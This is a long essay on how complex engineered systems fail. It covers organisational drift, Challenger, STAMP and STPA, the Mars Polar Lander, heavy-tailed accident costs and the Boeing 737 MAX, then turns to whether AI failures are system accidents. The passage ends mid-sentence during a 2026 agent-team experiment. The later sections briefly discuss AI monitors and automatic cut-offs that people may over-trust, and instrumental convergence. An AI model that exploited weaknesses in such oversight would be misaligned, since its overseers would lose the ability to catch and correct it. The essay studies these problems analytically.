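In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl to argue that the organisations had moved gradually towards an accident under pressure to cut costs. He denies that the accidents came from a coincidence of independent failures.

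Rasmussen imagines people at work as moving around in a space with three edges, which mark where the organisation goes bankrupt, where the workload becomes unacceptable, and where operation stops being safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work towards the third edge. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

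People often cannot tell when they are approaching the safety limit. A well-defended plant has several safeguards against the same accident, so breaching one usually has no visible effect. Whether one department can safely skip a check may depend on whether another has skipped its own. At Zeebrugge, separate groups made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and schedules. Each was trying to run its own part of the operation efficiently, and none could easily see the combined effect of these decisions.

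Rasmussen doubts that widening the safety margin solves the problem, because people adapt to it. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Rasmussen would rather make the limit of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it.

Bhopal fits this account well. Leveson describes how Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff at the plant before the disaster. Leveson and Rasmussen both conclude that when a system is in such a state, another event would have triggered an accident if the first had not. This is hard to prove because nobody can rerun history without the trigger. But a similar leak had occurred at Bhopal a year earlier without catastrophic results, which suggests that the final mistake was not a freak event.

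### How NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this kind of drift in the space shuttle Challenger disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster joints, which should not have happened. Engineers examined the damage, made changes and judged the next flight safe. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the fixes appeared to work because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept something that outsiders would see as a clear departure from the rules.

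The warnings were much less clear at the time than they look now. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Some incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected them to recur, while others recurred so often that they began to look normal. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so another one was not in itself alarming.

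The presidential commission that investigated Challenger wrote that NASA took growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan disagrees that anyone was knowingly gambling. NASA stopped flights for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, and engineers did not hide the erosion from their superiors. A formal four-level review examined the risks before each launch, but the people at the upper levels depended on the project engineers for their information, so they approved the same judgement several times. On the eve of the launch, engineers warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

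In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had grown to accept it. The investigation board found that the organisational causes of the Challenger accident were still present. This finding is strong support for Vaughan's account, but it is not fully independent, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff.

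Perrow's warning about hindsight is a more serious problem, because most of the anomalies NASA accepted did not destroy a shuttle. Vaughan shows convincingly how competent people can come to accept a dangerous flaw. But to use her idea as a warning, engineers would also need to be able to tell dangerous flaws from the many harmless ones before an accident.

### Safety as a constraint

Leveson extends this work into a general model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is a constraint, a rule about which states a system may enter, such as "water must start flowing before the catalyst does". Controllers, which may be programs, operators, managers, regulators or legislatures, enforce these constraints. Each level of controllers sets constraints for the level below and needs feedback about whether those constraints are working. An accident happens when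 the controllers do not enforce the constraints well enough.

Leveson points out that every controller needs a goal, sensors, a way to act and a model of the process it controls. The model may be a single temperature stored in a thermostat or an operator's whole understanding of a reactor. If it is wrong, the controller can do exactly the wrong thing while everything else works. The operators at Three Mile Island had a wrong model of the reactor when they cut the cooling water.

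A backup does not help if the controller doesn't know it is needed. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup in case the first did not open. An operator sent the command to open the first valve, and the indicator lights came on. But, as at Three Mile Island, the lights showed only whether the valve had power. The first valve had stayed shut. The operator saw no reason to open the second, and the system exploded.

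Feedback matters at higher levels too. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity from prosecution if they reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. After it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to a sixth of their previous level. Much of the drop was probably due to pilots reporting a smaller share of near-collisions, which left the regulator with much less information about them.

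STAMP also changes what investigators look for. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali in Colombia after a pilot entered "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer used that letter for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot's entry led to the wrong turn, including a missed cross-check, inconsistent charts, poor training and the lack of an international standard. An investigator who has to name one root cause can choose any of them. An investigator using STAMP asks which controls should have prevented the turn and why each was inadequate, and the answer includes all seven explanations.

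### A worked example: train doors

Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), applies the same idea before an accident. Analysts list the harms they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers and the commands each one can give, and ask when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for a computer that operates train doors.

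| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A command creates a hazard when given | The computer opens the doors between stations, while the train is moving |
| A necessary command is missing | Smoke fills a stopped train, and the computer does not open the doors |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer opens the doors a moment before the train has stopped at the platform |
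| A command lasts too long or ends too soon | The door keeps closing after it meets a passenger's arm, or stops closing before it latches |

Analysts turn each row into a constraint. The first becomes "the doors must stay closed while the train is moving", and the second "passengers must be able to get out in an emergency". The two can conflict when a burning train is still rolling to a stop, so the designers have to decide in advance what the doors should do.

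The next step is to ask how the computer could give an unsafe command. Suppose it judges the train's speed by counting turns of a wheel. On a wet rail the wheels can lock and slide. The sensor then reports that the wheel is not turning, and the computer records the train as stopped and opens the doors while the train is still moving. The sensor, computer and door motor have all worked as designed. A list of broken parts would not include this case, but asking how the computer's process model might be wrong could well reveal it. The designers could then add a second measure of speed that does not depend on the wheels.

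### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. JPL, which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the lander was probably lost because its software shut down the engines too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. So the software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing.

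The legs swung into position at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. This movement could jolt a sensor into signalling contact for a few hundredths of a second. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings. The software then stored the value "true" for that leg and had no instruction to reset it when the signal ended.

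At 40 metres, the software was due to start acting on the sensors. It first checked whether any of them was stuck in the "on" position. None was, because the jolt was long over, so they all passed. But the stored value was still "true", and the software turned off the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity of about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

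√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

about nine times the planned landing speed.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL's board could not rule out six other plausible causes, but it had little doubt about this one. When engineers deployed the legs of a similar lander in two tests at Martian temperatures, at least one leg each time gave a false signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines.

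Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals, and a system-level requirement prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground. The software specification included the neighbouring requirements but omitted that one. According to JPL, a test in June 1997 had revealed the false signals, but two weeks later the team reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In 1998 technicians tested the legs with the landing code running, but they had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring but never repeated the leg deployment.

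The lander project faced the pressures Rasmussen describes. JPL had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, itself a cheap mission. The outside review reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* estimated that the lander and its companion orbiter, which was also lost, were underfunded by about 30%.

Leveson classes this as an accident in which the components met their requirements, while JPL's board says that the software was "not properly implemented". Leveson is judging the software against its own specification, which it met, and the board is judging it against the requirement for the system as a whole, which it violated. Leveson's description is more useful for prevention, because a programmer who checked the code against the software specification would have found nothing wrong. In STAMP's terms, the software gave an unsafe command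 because its process model wrongly represented the lander as already on the ground.

### Whether the account predicts accidents

STAMP can explain any accident after it has happened, because if a system caused harm, some constraint must have been missing or poorly enforced. The claim that accidents come from inadequate control is therefore nearly true by definition. Leveson hypothesises only that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, so a fair test is whether it helps people find problems they would otherwise have missed.

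Reason saw the same problem in 1990, and wrote that the idea of latent conditions has little value if investigators can identify them only after an accident. To be useful, it needs signs of danger that people can measure in advance and that predict accident rates across many systems. Reason cites one encouraging result, from a 1983 study by Kjellén that compared safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. Top managers' concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by the quality of the company's safety information system. This is better evidence than another disaster report because it includes companies that did well, but it does not show whether those qualities caused the better records.

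Support for Rasmussen's model is more indirect. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift under a variety of conditions. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen describes could cause the drift, but because the modellers built those pressures in, it does not show how often real organisations behave this way. The Columbia accident is closer to a successful prediction. Vaughan had published an account of NASA's organisational problems in 1996, NASA did not fix all of them, and a similar accident followed. But Vaughan did not forecast which part would cause the accident or when, and the evidence comes from only one agency.

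The best evidence about hazard analysis methods would come from having two equally skilled teams examine the same design for the same number of hours, one using fault trees and the other STPA, without knowing which flaws the organisers had hidden in it. Leveson argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that fault trees suit parts that wear out at random and are not very effective against design errors, the only kind software has. The paper supports this with five space missions that went wrong, chosen because software was involved. These cases show that the existing methods missed important errors, but not that STPA would have caught them.

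One of the five, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, illustrates the argument about software well. Its designers planned for random hardware failures, so they programmed the guidance computer to shut down after an error and let a backup take over. The backup received the same unexpected input and also shut down, as designed. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

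The Mars Polar Lander gives a more mixed picture. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree and correctly identified a premature signal from the touchdown sensors as a danger. They dropped the matter because the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. Analysts using STPA would have listed the same danger as "engines shut down above the surface". Looking for false process models might have led them to ask what the software stored when the legs opened, but they would still have needed accurate information about the code. After the loss, investigators working from a fault tree also found a separate software error that could have prevented the lander from switching to its backup radio receiver. Fault trees can therefore help people find design errors in software if someone follows the branches into the code.

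A good argument for using STPA on systems with a lot of software is that analysts look directly for commands and beliefs that can be wrong while every part works. The spacecraft cases do not establish how much more analysts find with it in practice, or how much time it takes.

### The dispute over Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thinks the field pays too much attention to accidents. He calls the usual approach Safety-I, which tries to minimize the number of things that go wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, tries to maximize the number that go right. It treats people as a source of flexibility and studies how ordinary work succeeds, because he thinks success and failure arise in much the same way.

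In *Safety-III*, Leveson objects that this misdescribes safety engineering, which has always tried to prevent accidents before they happen, and that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A productive plant can still be unsafe, so more things going right does not mean fewer going wrong. Leveson also warns that a run of successes makes people overconfident, when the risk may be unchanged or may even rise as they take less care.

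Challenger is strong evidence for that warning. Each safe return strengthened NASA's belief that the damaged seals were acceptable, so the agency drew the wrong lesson from its successes. Anyone judging safety by the number of successful flights would have been reassured right up to Challenger's last launch.

But Hollnagel's interest in ordinary work is harder to dismiss, and Leveson's own theory gives a reason for it. Rasmussen found that workers hardly ever follow written instructions exactly, often for sensible reasons, and Leveson accepts this. If organisations drift through small changes in everyday practice, someone has to study that practice to notice the drift. It is useful to ask how much safety margin was left on a successful day. Safety-II is right to focus on everyday work, but people using it need Leveson's definition of a hazard to know what to look for.

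Leveson cites the steep fall in aviation accidents as evidence for the systems approach. Aviation has become much safer, and many of the improvements involved organisation and procedures as well as aircraft. But much else changed over the same decades, so the overall trend cannot establish how much one theory of safety contributed.

### When "broken" is the wrong word

The first claim of the broken-tool analogy is that a system loses abilities when it breaks. In the English reactor and, most probably, the Mars lander, nothing had lost an ability before the accident began. The lander's engines worked, and they shut down promptly on the software's command. Leveson reports that in almost all known accidents involving software, the software did something wrong rather than stop working. The word "broken" also fits these systems poorly because it suggests an earlier, healthy state to restore, and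 they had the flaw from the day they were built.

The second claim, that nothing in the system selects the harm, holds up better. The lander's software had no preference for a crash, and nobody at NASA wanted to lose a shuttle. Yet harm that nobody selects can still become steadily more likely. Leveson, following Rasmussen, describes how organisations adapt as optimisation, in which people search for cheaper and easier ways to work. This search fairly consistently erodes safety margins.

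Machines and organisations differ most on the third claim, that a broken system does not work against its repair. Engineers corrected the landing software for the next Mars lander by adding a line that reset the stored value, and nothing in the program counteracted the change. NASA was much harder to repair. After Challenger it set up a new safety office, but the safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Vaughan reports that other improvements were real but did not last, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. This could happen without anyone opposing the reforms, because the pressures that had weakened the old safeguards were still present and weakened the new ones too.

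## Whether failures of engineered systems lean toward particular harms

An engineered system's failures can lean toward particular harms even if nothing in the system aims at harm. When they fail, boilers tend to burst and dams tend to flood the land below them. Four things can make some harms more likely than others: the energy a system holds, the state its designers let it fall into, the links between its parts, and any feedback that steers it. Feedback is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a broken system selects the harm, because a controller responds to what happens around it.

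### Stored energy and the kind of harm

In 1961 the American psychologist James Gibson argued that injuries come from transfers of mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiant energy to the body. William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the US government's road safety agency, extended the idea to include injuries in which something interrupts the body's normal exchange of energy, as in drowning or frostbite.

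On this account, the energy in a machine limits the kinds of harm it can do. A steam boiler can scald people or throw metal at them, but it cannot give them radiation sickness. Engineers can therefore predict a good deal about an accident without knowing which part will fail. The first four of Haddon's ten countermeasures are to avoid building up the energy, hold less of it, prevent its release and slow its release. A factory that keeps a day's supply of a toxic chemical instead of a month's supply limits the damage from every kind of leak, including leaks nobody has thought of.

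Leveson points out that the most common accident models assume an uncontrolled release of energy or interference with its flow, and that information systems can cause other kinds of losses. A bank's ledger holds almost no energy, but a wrong entry can ruin a customer. We can extend the reasoning behind the energy models to these systems by asking what a system holds or controls. A program with access only to payroll records can corrupt or leak them, but it cannot overheat a reactor. If someone connects the program to the reactor's cooling valve, overheating becomes one of the harms it can cause.

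### Which way designers let a system fail

In early railway air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brakes on, so a broken pipe left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse's automatic brake, introduced in the 1870s, instead uses pressure in the pipe to hold the brakes off. When the pressure drops, a valve on each carriage feeds air to the brakes from the carriage's own tank. If two carriages separate and tear the hose between them, both halves of the train stop, so a fault that could cause a runaway in the older design may cause only a delay.

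A fail-safe design protects only against particular failures. The force in Westinghouse's brake still comes from stored air, so the brakes release if a train stands long enough for its tanks to leak empty. Crews therefore also set handbrakes on parked trains.

Designers also have to decide whom to protect. In a power cut, an electric lock on a fire exit should open so that nobody is trapped, while a bank vault should stay locked.

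Some systems have no safe "off" state. A train can stop and wait for help, but an aircraft that loses its engines can only glide down. The Ariane 5 rocket could not fly safely once its guidance computers had shut down. When stopping is dangerous, engineers have to keep the system working through a fault, usually with spare equipment and automatic controls. This avoids the harm of a sudden stop, but a controller may keep acting while something is wrong.

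### Why a few accidents do most of the damage

The links between parts affect how far damage spreads. When one failure can bring on another, very large accidents may be much more common than they would be if parts failed independently. Statisticians say that accident sizes have a heavy tail if the chance of an accident falls only slowly as its size increases. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, or power law:

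P(cost > x) = (x/u)^(−α), for x above a threshold u.

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. At α = 1, accidents ten times as costly are a tenth as likely, so accidents costing $1–10 billion add as much to the expected total as those costing $100 million to $1 billion. At α = 0.55, the more expensive group adds about 2.8 times as much as the other. If α is 1 or less and costs have no upper limit, the average cost is infinite.

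In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette fitted this model to the costs of nuclear accidents. According to their 2015 preprint, they searched published sources for accidents anywhere in the nuclear industry, from mines to power plants. They counted property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and legal claims, and added $6 million for each death. Accidents costing over $20 million became less frequent and levelled off at a little over one a year worldwide. After Three Mile Island, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the distribution of costs developed an extremely heavy tail. Chernobyl and Fukushima cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

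*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a summary of this work, suggests that past reforms apparently led to fewer but more costly accidents. The evidence for that is weak. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that the industry may also have reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if the plants had not changed. Two accidents also account for much of the heavy tail, and one of them happened at a Soviet plant that the American reforms did not cover.

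Wheatley and colleagues also argue that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", outliers too big even for the power law, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable past a certain point. In their preprint, they identify four such outliers in the amount of radiation released (p = 0.04). One is Three Mile Island, where people nearby received only a small dose, so a large release doesn't always cause great harm. The evidence for outliers in cost is weak (p ≈ 0.1). A related paper, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), concludes from the radiation and cost data together that the largest accidents are dragon kings.

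The evidence for the heavy tail itself is stronger. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) re-examines 125 nuclear accidents and incidents that cost more than $10 million. Its estimates of α are not stable, but it concludes that an infinite average is very likely. Real losses have an upper limit, so the average depends on where an analyst sets that limit. According to the preprint, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if the limit is the cost of Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if it is ten times higher.

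Electricity grids provide more data. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that the distribution of their sizes had a heavy tail. Weather played a part in about half of them, but excluding those hardly changed the distribution. This suggests that the size of a blackout depends more on the state of the grid than on what sets it off.

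The power-law fits are less certain than they look on a graph. Researchers often identify a power law by a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that many other distributions look straight there too. Only 59 of the 211 blackouts they studied were large enough to belong to the tail. A power law fitted those 59 well, but so did a log-normal curve. Clauset and his colleagues could not confidently rule out even an exponential curve, which would make the largest blackouts much rarer. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) criticises most of the earlier studies as too poor statistically to trust.

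Later studies used better methods. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, applied Clauset's method to 22 years of data. The power law fitted well in five of six cases, the exception being the power lost in blackouts on the eastern grid. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outages at five American utilities over 6 to 17 years. They found the tails of the cost distributions so heavy that four of the utilities would need at least a hundred times as many recorded events to estimate the average cost as to estimate the average logarithm of cost with the same precision.

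| What the researchers measured | Estimate of α | Chance that an event above the threshold is at least ten times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island (Wheatley and colleagues) | 0.5–0.6 | 25–32% |
| Cost of nuclear accidents, all years (*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*) | 0.40–0.78 | 17–40% |
| Customers affected by North American blackouts (Clauset and colleagues) | 1.3 | 5% |
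| Power lost in blackouts, western grid (Carreras and colleagues) | 0.98 | 10% |
| Power lost in blackouts, eastern grid, poor fit (Carreras and colleagues) | 0.82 | 15% |
| Cost of outages at five US utilities (Ahmad and Dobson) | 0.73–1.47 | 3–19% |

For planning, the exact curve may matter less than which blackouts cause most of the damage. Carreras and colleagues estimated in 2016 that blackouts of over 1,000 megawatts on the western grid carry about 3 to 12 times the risk (probability multiplied by cost) of medium-sized ones. They also warn that some measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay.

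Researchers still dispute why blackouts have this pattern. In 2004 Carreras and colleagues compared the grid to a sandpile that steepens as grains are added, until it produces slides of every size. In their model, rising demand similarly pushes a grid towards its limits, and upgrades after blackouts pull it back. Weron and Simonsen question this model in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*.

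*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation. When a grid breaks into pieces, the number of people who lose power depends mainly on the largest city in the affected piece, and city sizes themselves follow a power law. In American data, the exponents for blackout sizes and city sizes are very similar. If this explanation is right, links between parts still allow a blackout to spread, but the heavy tail comes from the distribution of city sizes. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, conclude that nobody has yet fully explained the pattern.

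None of these explanations involves a grid that favours large blackouts over small ones. The pattern also depends on design. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attribute 95% of nuclear operating risk to factors outside the plant. They calculate that new designs focused on those factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

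### How feedback gives an error a direction

A controller can turn a small fault into a steady push in one direction. A simple controller obeys the equation

dx/dt = −k(x − r),

where x is the quantity it controls, such as the temperature of a room, r is the target, and k is a positive number for how strongly it reacts. The left side is the rate at which x changes. If the room is colder than the target, x − r is negative and the temperature rises. If the room is too warm, the temperature falls. Starting from x₀, the temperature after time t is

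x(t) = r + (x₀ − r)e^(−kt).

The last term shrinks towards zero, so the room settles at the target whatever its starting temperature. If the target is 20°C, the room starts at 15°C and k = 0.5 per hour, the gap falls from 5 degrees to about 1.8 in two hours.

Now suppose that the sensor is wrong by a fixed amount b, so it reports x + b. The controller acts on the report:

dx/dt = −k(x + b − r).

The temperature stops changing when x = r − b. If the sensor reads five degrees low (b = −5), the room settles at 25°C. The error is steady and always in the same direction. Since k does not appear in this equation, a stronger controller only reaches the wrong temperature sooner.

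A stronger controller is also harder to counteract. If the owner opens a window that cools the room by d degrees an hour, the room settles at r − b − d/k. When d is 2, opening the window lowers the settling temperature by four degrees if k is 0.5, but by only one degree if k is 2.

A reversed sign has a different effect. If someone wires the heating so that it responds the wrong way round, the equation becomes dx/dt = k(x − r), and the error grows:

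x(t) − r = (x₀ − r)e^(kt).

With k = 0.5 per hour, an error of a tenth of a degree grows to about 5.5 degrees in eight hours. The room gets hotter if it started slightly too warm and colder if it started slightly too cool. In a real system, the error stops growing when the equipment reaches its limits or something breaks. A coding mistake once similarly reversed a language model's training signal.

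### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a working controller acted on a false sensor reading. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the sensor reading was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Flightradar24 notes that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

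During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. Bellamy (2019) reports that the safety assessment rated an unintended MCAS command only as "major", so nobody had to analyse its failure conditions further. Boeing reasoned that pilots could correct the stabilizer or switch off its motor.

Commercial pressure, which Rasmussen saw as a general cause of shrinking safety margins, also contributed. According to Kroll and colleagues, it led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system. Boeing told regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the 737 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

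On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped MCAS by switching off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. They reported some of the faults afterwards but did not mention the shaking column or the switches they had used.

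The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610. Whenever the captain used the electric controls to bring the nose back up, the correction reset MCAS, which waited about five seconds and pushed the nose down again. This happened more than twenty times. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned the system. While dealing with several alerts and frequent radio calls, the pilots began the checklist for conflicting airspeed readings and did not identify the stabilizer as the problem. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

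On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabilizer by hand against the force of the air. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year.

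Investigators disagreed about some of the causes of the second crash. The Ethiopian report, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, listed the repeated commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably knocked off part of the sensor, and wanted the report to include the crew's handling of the emergency as a cause too. The dispute affects how much blame falls on Boeing, but both sides accepted that MCAS had repeatedly lowered the nose in response to false data.

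The equation with the biased sensor is a rough model of the Lion Air crash, where b is 21 degrees and the captain supplies the opposing push. The equation describes smooth movement, while MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, but in both cases the controller keeps cancelling the correction because its reading remains wrong. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column. The first change makes a false reading less likely to trigger MCAS, and the other two ensure that pilots can still counter it if one does.

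### Whether anything selects the harm

The claim that nothing selects the harm holds up well for a snapped part such as a brake cable, which cannot compare possible outcomes, but it is weaker for a controller. MCAS used a sensor reading to determine when to move the stabilizer, and each time the pilots raised the nose, it pushed the nose back down. The harm therefore had a consistent direction, which the system maintained against the pilots' opposition. But that direction came from the sensor's error. If the sensor had read 21 degrees too low instead of too high, MCAS would have stayed idle, perhaps even when the aircraft needed it. The program selected a movement of the stabilizer, but it did not select a crash, because nothing in it represented the ground or the passengers.

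MCAS also had only one way to act. When the crew on the flight to Jakarta switched off the stabilizer motor, MCAS did not lower the nose with another control surface or turn the motor back on. A system that can choose among many means could respond differently to being blocked. The instrumental convergence thesis is about which means such systems would tend to choose.

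## The case for treating AI failures as accidents of a complex system

An AI agent can act in many more ways than MCAS could, but some researchers think the danger lies in the larger system around the agent, not in its range of actions. They argue that AI usually fails as part of a hospital, an army or a company, and that research on earlier accidents already explains much of what goes wrong. Some say that AI systems are complex and tightly coupled, as Perrow said of nuclear plants. Others say that safety depends on the organisation that uses a model, or that AI is a technology like electricity, whose failures society can learn to contain. These arguments don't depend on each other, and some rely more than others on the broken-tool analogy.

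### Normal accidents in AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI and concluded that many AI systems may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear plants or aircraft. Operators often cannot see how a model reaches its answers. When an answer is wrong, nobody may be able to tell whether the cause is a faulty sensor, skewed training data, a virus or an input that an attacker designed to mislead the model. Operators may also not recognize near misses, so they lose the chance to learn from them.

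AI systems can also be tightly coupled. In financial markets and computer networks, programs respond to one another faster than a person can step in. Maas warns that military systems could escalate a conflict in the same way. Maas also applies Perrow's warning about added safety devices to AI monitors and automatic cut-offs, which people may trust too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down, although human operators were nominally in control.

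Maas does not claim that all AI is like this. A biased program that advises judges can do serious harm, but courts act slowly enough for people to check its advice.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy argued that AI was moving towards the part of Perrow's grid that contains nuclear plants. Early translation programs worked in stages, and developers could check each stage's result. A single neural network now does the whole job, with no intermediate results to check. Bianchi and colleagues conceded that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. That has begun to change as developers build teams of agents that pass work to one another.

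Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's. Models are easy to obtain, so accidents can start in many more places than they could with reactors. Models are also incomplete, meaning they work only up to a certain level of accuracy. The researchers ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time, and suggest that the answer depends on what happens when the plant fails.

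One proposed remedy is to loosen the coupling. If a language model could operate a car's brakes and steering, for example, the driver could be required to confirm each action on a screen. This would help with decisions that aren't urgent, but a driver has no time to read a screen in an emergency, and may learn to press "yes" without reading it.

The evidence for system accidents in AI is weaker than proponents of the argument suggest. In one case that Bianchi and colleagues cite, Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a man's arrest. One component produced a wrong output and people believed it, so this looks more like an ordinary component failure. Bianchi and colleagues also present Chernobyl as a confirmation of Perrow's theory, though Perrow classed it as avoidable. Their conclusion that a normal accident in AI is only a matter of time is as hard to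 disprove as Perrow's theory. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) contains a more testable version, in which such accidents become more common as AI components grow more complex and take on broader roles.

### Safety as a property of the organisation

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew on the high-reliability researchers instead. He argues that when mistakes could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation. Kroll and colleagues develop a similar view from past disasters whose lessons they think AI developers have not learned.

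Organisations can misjudge risks even when they are looking for them. A healthcare model in the United States helped decide which high-risk patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of each patient's treatment to measure how ill they were. But Black patients there spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias and still missed this. A better accuracy score would not have revealed the mistake, because a model could predict costs perfectly and still make it.

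Safe components do not guarantee a safe system. Developers test models for bias or toxic language and add filters to catch bad outputs. Kroll and colleagues consider such measures necessary but not sufficient, because safety also depends on where and how people use the model.

Kroll and colleagues also criticise organisations that push responsibility onto whoever is closest to the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman it had failed to recognise as she crossed the road with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe the driver as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure. People monitoring a machine tend to lose concentration when they rarely have to intervene, so the driver was always a weak safeguard.

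Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running, as an example of better practice. Managers decide in advance how much downtime they will accept. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service exceeds its allowance, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and reviews what happened afterwards. This works partly because downtime hurts the company itself. When the harm falls on other people, they expect that regulation or public pressure will have to motivate companies.

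They are more sceptical about appointing an official critic. Colleagues tend to ignore objections they regard as a formality, so a critic also needs information, protection from retaliation and some power over decisions.

### An experiment with teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether organisation matters when all the workers are AI agents. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running the same model. In the basic team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder, and the coders could not message one another.

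In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost

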